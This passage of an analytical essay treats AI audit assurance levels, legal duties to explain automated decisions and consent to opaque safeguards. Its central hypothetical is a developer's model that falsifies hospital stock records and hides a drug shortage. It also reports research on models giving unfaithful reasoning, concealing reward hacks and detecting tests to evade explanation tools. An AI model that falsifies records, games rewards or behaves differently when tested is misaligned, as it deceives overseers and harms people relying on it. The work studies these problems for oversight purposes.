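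| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeats some of the company's tests, studies safety cases and records of decisions, interviews staff | Problems in systems outside the sample, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has the model weights, monitors training and releases as they happen, may examine anything | Sophisticated deception, weaknesses unknown to the whole industry |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds checks on computing hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Little, if the checks themselves work |

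The researchers thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and recommended it as a minimum for all leading developers. They recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if companies and funders invested soon, but they were unsure of both dates.

The higher levels mostly protect against a developer that conceals things. An AAL-1 audit relies largely on the company's word, while an AAL-4 audit is meant to convince a reader who assumes the company is lying. The higher levels are valuable when an auditor suspects a secret model or a doctored test, but Tolland has neither. If Tolland opened everything to inspection for years, the auditor would become more certain that its account was true, including its statement that nobody understands the method.

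Tolland could therefore reach a high level for claims about its procedures, such as who approved the release or whether the model on sale is the one it tested. For claims about behaviour, the level would depend on the tests and how closely they resembled customers' use. But Tolland's safety case contains almost no support for the claim that the model stays honest in unfamiliar situations, and an auditor must verify most or all of the safety case at AAL-2 and every important part of it at AAL-3.

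An auditor could still issue a high-assurance opinion on Tolland's training, because assurance levels measure confidence in a conclusion, and the conclusion may be unfavourable. For example, the auditor could be very confident that Tolland has not shown that its training works outside the tests. Tolland would mislead people if it advertised such an audit by its level alone.

Even at AAL-3, the proposal accepts some uncertainties, including unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. This caveat is reasonable for a developer with a well-understood method, but for Tolland it covers the main thing a customer would want to know. AAL-4 requires a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance. Tolland could qualify if that means knowing what systems exist and how they are connected, but no amount of inspection would be enough if it includes knowing why the training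 works.

### The duties now arriving

Developers have so far mostly submitted to outside review by choice. In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its work, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI took a partial step in November by giving Apollo Research access to some of its internal records. Embedded evaluators can watch decisions being made, whereas an ordinary auditor has to reconstruct them. At Tolland, they could have asked before the launch why nobody had tested a pharmacy. But a developer that grants this access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

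At the end of September, President Trump announced that leading technology companies had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Since nobody can enforce the accord in court, its effect depends on what the companies choose to have audited and whether they publish the results.

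On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the CBS headline. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register as an auditor. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who can show the state that they know how to assess AI risks.

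Under independence rules, registered auditors may not have interests that would impair their objectivity, send someone who was responsible for the same work at the company within the past 12 months, or evaluate their own earlier work. The last rule comes closest to addressing the problem of shared AI tools, but it covers auditors, not their software, so a firm could apparently use one copy of a model to check what another copy had designed. An audit report must also describe the limits of the audit, and an auditor could disclose there that nobody can explain the training.

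Newsom followed the laws with an executive order on 18 September. It brought forward some deadlines, so the registry should open in 2027, and required a state agency to consult national experts on stronger measures. According to Mondaq, their recommendations were due by 16 November 2026 and were to cover a "kill switch" verified by the government, and verification organisations that would be placed inside the leading AI companies and would check the companies' risk assessments.

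In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to companies with revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million the first time a company breaks the law and $3 million after that. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

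Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an outside auditor must be competent in the safety of these models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must provide all the materials reasonably necessary, but it can forbid the auditor from copying them or taking notes. The report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out its safety rules, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

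This would have told Tolland's customers something useful about the safety chief, since an auditor who assessed her power properly would have asked whether she could stop a release. But the Act requires an audit of compliance. The company must publish a safety framework, much like the one California's SB 53 requires, and follow it. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially done so. Tolland could comply fully while using a training method that nobody understands, provided it assessed the risk and reviewed the safeguard as it had promised. The Act is also concerned with catastrophes on about the same scale as those in OpenAI's framework, so an audit might never cover one hospital's stockroom.

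TechNet, an industry group, objected to the bill because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. He is probably right about work that resembles ordinary auditing, such as checking whether a company followed its own written rules. TechNet's objection is more serious when auditors must judge whether a safeguard is good enough, and most serious when the method is opaque. Two competent auditors could then look at the same 3,000 passes and disagree about how far to trust them, and they would have no explanation of the method to settle the disagreement.

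The Act does offer a way to let auditors check whether a developer understands its alignment method. Tolland could promise in its framework not to release a model until at least one of its experts can explain why the training works and predict where it would fail. The company would then have to keep that promise, and an auditor could test it by asking the expert for predictions and checking them against the model. But the Act doesn't require developers to make such a promise, and a developer that wanted to use an opaque method would leave it out.

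## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

An auditor's report goes to regulators, customers or the public, but some laws also let a person affected by an automated decision demand to know how the company reached it. Lawmakers wrote these rules with credit scores and job applications in mind. Courts have since had to decide what counts as an explanation of software that the person affected could never follow, and a company like Tolland would need to know what they decided.

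### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

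Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase gives anyone a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The regulation mentions an explanation only in its preamble, which isn't binding by itself. The Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic. The firm pleaded trade secrecy in court and lost in 2019. It had told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused because it thought the firm had already done enough.

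CK sued again, and this time the Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm had told her something untrue. The information she received, including a score, indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert recommended that the firm disclose its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year so she could check her own. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

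The Court of Justice held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Court took those two nouns from the Czech and Polish versions of the regulation, which use them where the English version has "logic". The Court reasoned mainly that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

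Paragraphs 59 to 62 of the judgment set out what would satisfy this duty. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used. The firm must explain the process however complex it is. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

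The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrecy to withhold explanations. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This procedure works fairly well for a method that is secret in Burrell's sense, but a judge who reads Tolland's code in private will understand it no better than Tolland's engineers do.

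### Explaining a result without knowing the mechanism

Consider how a company would find out what different data would have done. Suppose a lender has a program *f* that turns an applicant's data *x* into a score, and it refuses anyone whose score is below *t*. For a rejected applicant, the lender looks for altered data *x*′, as close as possible to *x*, such that

*f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*

To find a change that would reverse a loan refusal, a lender only has to run its decision program repeatedly on slightly changed inputs. If raising an applicant's monthly income from €1,900 to €2,100 turns the refusal into an acceptance, the lender can truthfully tell her so, even if nobody there knows how the program weighs income. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for the GDPR.

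A company can therefore sometimes meet a duty to give reasons for a result without knowing the mechanism that produced it. The judgment doesn't guarantee this, because the Court was discussing one kind of credit profiling, left the matter to the Vienna court, and elsewhere refers to an explanation of how the mechanism functions. A stricter national court could ask for more. Still, the Court did not require companies to use only software they understand.

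An explanation of this kind can be true and still mislead. The same applicant might also have succeeded if she had lived in a different postcode or been six years older. All three statements are accurate, but the lender will probably choose the one about income because she is least likely to challenge it. This danger is real, since the factors that the expert listed in CK's case included date of birth, address and sex. The duty to tell her which data the firm used gives her some protection. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press summary of the judgment, goes slightly further, stating that she must be able to understand how the firm used them.

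The technique also works best when the inputs are few and separate, as they are on a loan application, but Tolland's model reads free text and stock records. After the stroke, an investigator could rerun the model without the missing delivery and see whether it still falsified the figures. If it did not, she would know what had triggered the falsification in this pharmacy, but not why the training had allowed it or what else might trigger another.

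### When the explanation is false

Rerunning a program with different data is a form of measurement. A company using a language model has a much easier option, because anyone can ask the model why it reached a decision and get a fluent answer.

That answer may have little to do with what happened inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found two processes running in parallel inside the model, one estimating the rough total and the other working out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The explanation was plausible, but the model had not used that method.

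Researchers have also measured how often this happens with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. The measure was therefore

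faithfulness = switched answers whose written reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers switched to match the hint

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% on average and DeepSeek's R1 scored 39%. The models often argued for the hinted answer on other grounds.

A second experiment in the same work is closer to Tolland's problem. The team trained models in artificial settings where a model could earn a high reward for a wrong answer by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to do this on almost every question, but in most of the settings they mentioned the flaw in less than 2% of their written reasoning. A developer that relied on that reasoning to learn what its training had rewarded would have missed the flaw.

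Other evidence is more encouraging. METR argued in August 2025 that such tests use hints so simple that a model doesn't need to reason about them in writing. When METR made the hints complicated enough to require working out, the models nearly always showed that they were using them. A model's written reasoning may thus be a good guide to long plans but not to quick biases, which could easily lead to a credit refusal or an account ban. All these figures describe models from 2025 that developers have since replaced, so the rates may differ for current ones.

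A false explanation doesn't satisfy the GDPR, because the company must explain what it "actually applied". In CK's case, the Court held that the firm must explain how it had reached the actual result. CK could tell that something was wrong because the firm had told her she had good credit, but the phone company had turned her down. A language model's false explanation will usually fit the decision, so the person who receives it has no such clue that it is false.

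If a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is a missed payment, someone can check this fairly simply by removing the missed payment and running the model again. If the model still refuses the loan, the missed payment probably wasn't decisive, or at least wasn't the only sufficient reason. But the company has to be honest about the system it reruns. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real data but not when they detected the artificial inputs that two popular explanation tools generate. The tools then reported harmless reasons for discriminatory decisions. A model that detects a test could defeat a rerun in the same way, and could also defeat Tolland's 3,000 scenarios.

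### Refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Stating that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

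The notice requires less detail than the European explanation. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors the system scored and must include every principal one, so the lender has to know which factors mattered most.

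Even giving specific reasons for a refusal can be difficult with modern software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque. The agency added in a footnote that explanations generated after the fact only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. A lender that could not identify the true reasons for a refusal therefore could not lawfully use the algorithm. In a second circular, in 2023, the agency warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if it wasn't the real one.

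The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty itself survives because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the agency now regards guidance as generally non-binding and unable to create rights. On that view, the withdrawal did not change the law, and a court could still adopt the circulars' reading of Regulation B. But lenders that want to use opaque models no longer face a standing warning from a federal regulator that opacity is no defence.

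The CFPB has since changed Regulation B too. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, lists three major changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns the notice, but one makes it less useful. The agency now holds that the Act does not cover policies that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others. An applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her may now be able to do less about it.

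### The AI Act's right and its start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a newer right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes uses in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, from the leasing trade body Leaseurope, notes that judging people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Article 86 excludes systems that run critical infrastructure.

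*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence when it covers the case.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR may not. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. The Court of Justice made this harder in the 2023 SCHUFA case, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The AI Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), so an employee's approval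 does not remove the right to an explanation under Article 86.

The date on which the right begins is confusing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an unofficial copy, gives 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, did not change that date. Its text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For systems on the Annex III list, those rules apply from 2 December 2027.

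This right has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Someone who invokes the right before then will probably be told that no system yet qualifies. They could reply that the list of high-risk systems is already part of the Act, and no court has decided which view is correct.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. If a bank installs a scoring system in 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it may never have to explain a decision under Article 86, although it could still have to under the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

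The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the hospital case that would be the hospital, not Tolland. Article 86 doesn't oblige the deployer to explain how a developer made the system, and a deployer can describe what the system contributed to a decision without knowing how it was made.

### The teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district used to judge its teachers partly by a score from SAS, a software company. The score estimated how much a teacher had improved her pupils' test results compared with the company's statistical predictions. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept the details secret, and the district did not verify the scores itself. The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge allowed part of its case to go to trial.

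The part of the case that survived concerned fair procedure. Under the US Constitution, a public employer can't take away a job in which an employee has a protected interest without giving her a fair chance to object. Errors in the data or code could make a score wrong, and the district conceded that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. Correcting a mistake was also difficult, because changing one score could alter the rest. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

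The judge rejected the union's other argument, that the scores measured teaching so badly that it was irrational to use them. The constitution allows governments to use imprecise measures, so a public employer may rely on one, provided that the employee can check whether the employer has applied it to her correctly.

Tolland could pass that test more easily than SAS could. Outsiders can read its code, run it and confirm that the engineers correctly carried out a method nobody understands. Such a check would help a teacher who suspects a typing error, but it would not tell the stroke patient why the training failed. The constitutional duty also binds only public bodies, so it might apply to a public hospital but not to Tolland.

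The judge wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the right remedy is to strike down the policy of using it, without forcing disclosure of the algorithm. A court can use this remedy to stop an organisation from acting on an unexplained result, whether the explanation is being withheld or doesn't exist.

### What the duties reach

Each statutory duty applies only to decisions about a particular person. Tolland's training method did not involve such a decision, and neither did the model's falsification of the stock record.

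| Event | GDPR explanation | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's software refuses a loan | Yes | Yes in principle, where the GDPR doesn't cover it | Yes |
| A safety classifier closes someone's account | Probably, if the loss is serious | No, unless the use is on the Annex III list | No |
| Tolland's model hides a drug shortage | Probably not | Probably not | No |
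| Tolland adopts its training method | No | No | No |

The stroke patient could argue that the false record affected her very seriously. But the record described boxes of medicine and contained none of her personal data, and nobody had used the model to decide her treatment. A duty to explain is even less likely to cover the search for the method, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, as a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows.

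An account ban is different. Suppose Tolland uses the same opaque method to train a safety classifier, a second model that checks customers' conversations for dangerous requests and closes accounts automatically. The classifier bans a chemistry teacher in Vienna who uses her account to run her tutoring business, and she loses her lesson plans and several weeks' income.

She has a good claim under the GDPR. The classifier used her personal data, no human took part, and the effect on her livelihood was serious. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted a similar claim, ordering Uber to explain its decisions to drivers whose accounts it had shut over suspected fraud, because the human review had been little more than symbolic. Someone who used Tolland's model only to plan holidays would have a weaker claim. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms and other hosting services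 to give a reason when they suspend an account, but how far that duty covers chatbots is unsettled.

Tolland can probably answer the teacher even though nobody understands the training. Its engineers remove her messages one at a time and rerun the classifier. When they remove a question from 4 March about mixing chlorine compounds, the classifier leaves the account open. Tolland tells her this and names the rule that the question appeared to break. She replies that she was preparing a lesson on swimming-pool safety, and an employee restores the account. The explanation let her understand and contest the decision, which the Court of Justice said is the purpose of the right.

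This won't work if the classifier reacted to a pattern across 400 conversations, so that removing any single message makes no difference, or if it learned a category of danger that matches none of Tolland's written rules. Tolland would then have no short and truthful account of the criteria, and the Court has ruled that complexity is no excuse. Tolland could sensibly treat the classifier's output as a warning and have an employee decide each such case on grounds she can state.

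The teacher could also argue that the "procedure and principles" include the training itself, but that argument seems unlikely to succeed. The Court tied those words to the use of a person's own data to reach a specific result, and Tolland had trained the classifier on other people's conversations before the teacher opened an account.

### Whether to extend the duty to safety measures

It is strange that a person can demand an explanation after losing a phone contract worth €10 a month but not after having a stroke because a safeguard failed. A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to explain their alignment methods as well as individual decisions.

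Explanations of single decisions also don't identify a cause the decisions share. If the classifier wrongly bans a thousand chemistry teachers, each can get her account back, but Tolland still can't tell what to fix or who will be banned next. A duty to explain affects developers too. The CFPB's withdrawn circular gave lenders a reason to choose models whose credit denials they could explain. A similar rule for alignment methods would give developers a reason to fund research into why their methods work, or to keep using ones they understand.

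One objection to extending the right to an explanation to training methods is that the right exists so that people can contest decisions. A model's training affects all its users a little, and hardly any of them could use an explanation of it, so it is unclear who would hold the right. This is a good argument against giving it to each individual, but a regulator could hold it on everyone's behalf.

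Another objection is that the rule could lead to deaths if opaque methods make models more honest. The stakes are lower for lenders, because a slightly less accurate credit model rarely injures anybody. But Tolland defends its release with the same argument, which is weak in both cases because good test scores don't show that the method is better in use.

Security is a more specific worry, because a precise account of what triggers a safety classifier helps people evade it. Tolland would have good grounds to withhold the exact wording from a customer it suspected of trying to make a weapon. As with trade secrets, it could show the details to an authority or a court and give the customer a shorter version. But automatically refusing everyone on security grounds would repeat the mistake in the Austrian law.

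I give the most weight to the objection that a duty to explain what nobody understands will produce explanations anyway, if only because there are measurements to support it. Tolland could ask an AI system to write an explanation, which would be fluent and might be false. A customer who reads a convincing story about why the model is honest may rely on the model more than a customer who has learned that nobody knows.

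A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would require developers to state what they know about a method, what they have only tested, and what nobody can explain. When they explain a particular decision, they would also have to disclose whether the explanation came from rerunning the system or from the model's description of itself. Tolland could have complied on the day of release, and the hospital would have had information it needed.

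In the EU, the AI Office could already demand such a statement. The Omnibus lets it order companies to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. This power covers systems built on the same company's general-purpose model, as Tolland's would be. During an inspection, the Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to compel correct or complete answers. If Tolland replied that nobody knows why its training works, the answer would be correct, and arguably complete. The Office could then ask what Tolland had done about its ignorance before it sold the model to a hospital. The Office can order a company that breaks the Act to remedy the breach, but no one has yet tested whether releasing a model with an unexplained safeguard would by itself break the Act.

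## Whether the public can consent to a safeguard nobody can explain

Suppose that before the release Tolland had told everyone that no human could explain the training, listed what its 3,000 tests covered, and let customers decide. After the stroke, its lawyers might argue that people had accepted the risk. A surgeon does no wrong if a patient who gave informed consent dies of a complication she knew about, and Tolland would want the same defense. Whether that defense would work depends on what consent requires and who would have to give it.

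### What makes consent informed

Medicine has the most detailed theory of consent. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's 1986 book, lists five elements that most writers agree on: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. On the usual definition, a patient gives informed consent to an operation if she is competent to decide, receives a thorough account of the operation, understands the account, and voluntarily agrees.

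Faden and Beauchamp think this definition owes too much to malpractice law, which is mostly about what doctors must disclose. A doctor who already knows all about an operation can consent to it without any disclosure. They define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, in which a patient who has substantial understanding and is substantially free of other people's control intentionally authorises a professional to act. Going along with something is not enough. A child who submits to a punishment at school hasn't authorised it, and neither has a patient who signs a form because the doctor told her to.

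The two philosophers distinguish this from consent that only satisfies an institution's rules. Some health workers speak of "consenting the patient", meaning getting a signature. A customer who clicks "I agree" to Tolland's terms of service has probably consented only in this institutional sense.

According to Faden and Beauchamp, a person who authorises an act normally also takes on at least some of the responsibility for its consequences, provided that the professional carries it out without negligence. Tolland would therefore benefit if people came to believe that the public had consented, and the public has a reason to be strict about what counts as consent.

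### Whether consent requires knowing the mechanism

Neither definition mentions a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her values. Under any of these standards, patients would generally want to know what the treatment might do to them and what they could do instead, and few would ask for the molecular pathway.

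According to the encyclopedia, writers on consent generally accept that a patient can also consent when some side effects are still undiscovered, even by doctors, if the only reason is that research is at an early stage. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person giving it doesn't understand everything the other side ought to disclose. They begin with a 1963 scandal in which researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* says a person must at least understand what she is authorising, so those patients could not consent.

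It seems that someone can consent to an opaque safeguard if she knows it is opaque. The statement "Nobody knows why this works or when it would fail" is easy to understand. The first volunteers to take a new drug agree to something similar.

But a hospital patient also needs to know the risks and the alternatives, and Tolland can tell her little about either. If she asked how likely the model was to falsify the drug records, Tolland could only cite tests that left out pharmacies. The mechanism matters to her because understanding a treatment is one of the two main ways to estimate its risks, along with trying it on people like her.

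### The comparison with medicine

Medicine often relies on trials alone. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and they are still unsure why it works. Doctors have also done harm by trusting explanations that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Other researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying more often than those who were not.

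Some philosophers of medicine conclude that doctors should choose the more accurate AI system over the more explainable one wherever causes are poorly understood. If the more explainable system misses a patient's tumour, her health suffers because her doctors chose explainability over accuracy. Tolland could make the same argument about alignment, where theory is weaker than in medicine.

The argument is good, but it gives Tolland little support because its defenders attach conditions. They would let hospitals use an opaque system only for tasks on which researchers have tested it, and they want trials that compare it with existing care and measure what happens to patients. A program for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why the conditions matter. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction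 was accurate, but a doctor who relied on it to send those patients home could have killed them. By this standard, Tolland should have sold its model only for the kinds of work covered by its tests.

People also dispute whether the more accurate system helps patients more. A doctor may ignore a correct warning she doesn't understand, or follow a wrong one because the system is usually right. Patients might then do better with a less accurate system that she can question. Something similar happened in the pharmacy, where the pharmacist stopped counting the stock by hand.

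Tolland could have tested its method in a hospital trial without understanding it. Suppose 100 hospitals take part. Half, chosen at random, get a model trained the older way, the rest get one trained the new way, and staff count the stock every night. If each hospital makes 200 stock entries a day, each group makes a million entries in 100 days. If the older model falsified one entry in 10,000, it would produce about 100 false records. If the new model produced only 50, chance would be an unlikely explanation, assuming the false records were independent of one another. The nightly count would keep patients fairly safe during the trial.

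Such a trial would give a hospital much of what a drug trial gives a patient. But it would cover only pharmacies, and Tolland sells its model to anyone for almost any purpose. Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model usually has no list of approved uses, and at most a list of forbidden ones.

### People whom nobody asked

A patient can refuse lithium, but the woman who had the stroke had no chance to refuse Tolland's model. She didn't buy it or use it, and she probably didn't know the hospital had it. An administrator accepted the risk for the hospital, although it fell on patients, who could miss their medicine.

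Suppose the hospital had told her. Her consent still might not have been voluntary, because she needed treatment and may have had nowhere else to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky study. Some philosophers think his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But by that reasoning, a rich woman could not consent to an unpleasant drug that was her only hope, which seems wrong. One possible answer is that an offer undermines consent only if the offer itself unfairly takes away the person's other options. On this view, her agreement would be worth very little if the hospital had already scrapped its old stock system when it asked her.

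Yet it would be strange to require a patient's consent to a model used in a hospital stockroom. Hospitals don't ask patients to approve the refrigerators or the stockroom software, and governments change traffic rules without asking each citizen, although the changes affect how many people die. The model raises much the same problem as research on anonymised health records, which the encyclopedia discusses. The main danger there is a data breach, which few patients can assess, so asking each of them may protect nobody. Technical and legal safeguards would protect them better, together with a democratic decision about whatever risk remains.

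Unanimous consent would also be impossible in practice. If a hospital treats 10,000 people a year, and each is 99.9% likely to agree independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. A rule that everyone at risk must consent would amount to a ban.

### When one person may put another at risk

If Tolland can't get everyone's consent, it needs another justification for putting people at risk. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a probability of harm must be before someone can impose it on another person without violating her rights. If the answer is zero, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. But any higher threshold looks arbitrary, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

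The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has developed one answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines in its entry on risk. In his view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but other considerations can override it, for example if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them benefits from being allowed to drive. In a complex society, people exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, and the system has to make up for some of the resulting inequalities.

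The patient might benefit from Tolland's model if it keeps the shelves better stocked than the staff did. Tolland makes money and faces no comparable risk from her, so the exchange is much less even than the one between drivers. Whether she gains overall depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows. An expert's estimate would not settle the question, because, as Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, exact probabilities from experts remove uncertainty only for someone who is completely convinced by them. If Tolland's safety chief told the patient that the model falsifies fewer than one record in 1,000, she would still have to decide how far to believe this about a pharmacy.

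In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it deprives them of a safe option. If I set a trap on one of two paths through a wood, a walker who avoids it still had only one safe path. On this view, Tolland and the hospital may also have wronged the patients who got their medicine on time. A critic could reply that these patients lost nothing they would notice, and that a risk reflects the limits of people's knowledge more than the actual situation. Still, Oberdiek's view gives Tolland a reason to disclose what it doesn't know, because a hospital that knows what might go wrong can keep counting its stock.

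The probability of a harm may not be all that matters. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes it from how far the harm would depart from the normal course of events. When a careful driver with good brakes hits someone, people assume that something abnormal happened, such as a burst tyre. Tolland can't assure the patient that hiding shortages would be abnormal, because for all it knows, its training normally produces that behaviour in a pharmacy.

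People also disagree about which risks are worse. The standard method in decision theory multiplies the probability of each outcome by how bad it is. By this measure, a 1 in 100,000 chance that 50 people die (0.0005 expected deaths) is better than a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies (0.001 expected deaths). The encyclopedia's entry on risk notes that a cautious person might reasonably choose the second risk to avoid the larger disaster. Tolland's customers could face the same choice. If 500 hospitals use one model, a hidden flaw could affect many of them at once, whereas human stock clerks make their mistakes separately. Engineers have no special authority on how much worse simultaneous errors are than separate ones.

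A legislature, or a regulator acting under its laws, can decide such questions for everyone. Its approval is weaker than consent, because it binds the patient even if she voted against the government. But this approval avoids the stalemate, and the legislature or regulator can demand conditions that no single patient could negotiate.

### Moral arguments for explanation

European law sometimes gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Philosophers have offered several reasons for such a right, and some might also apply to safeguards.

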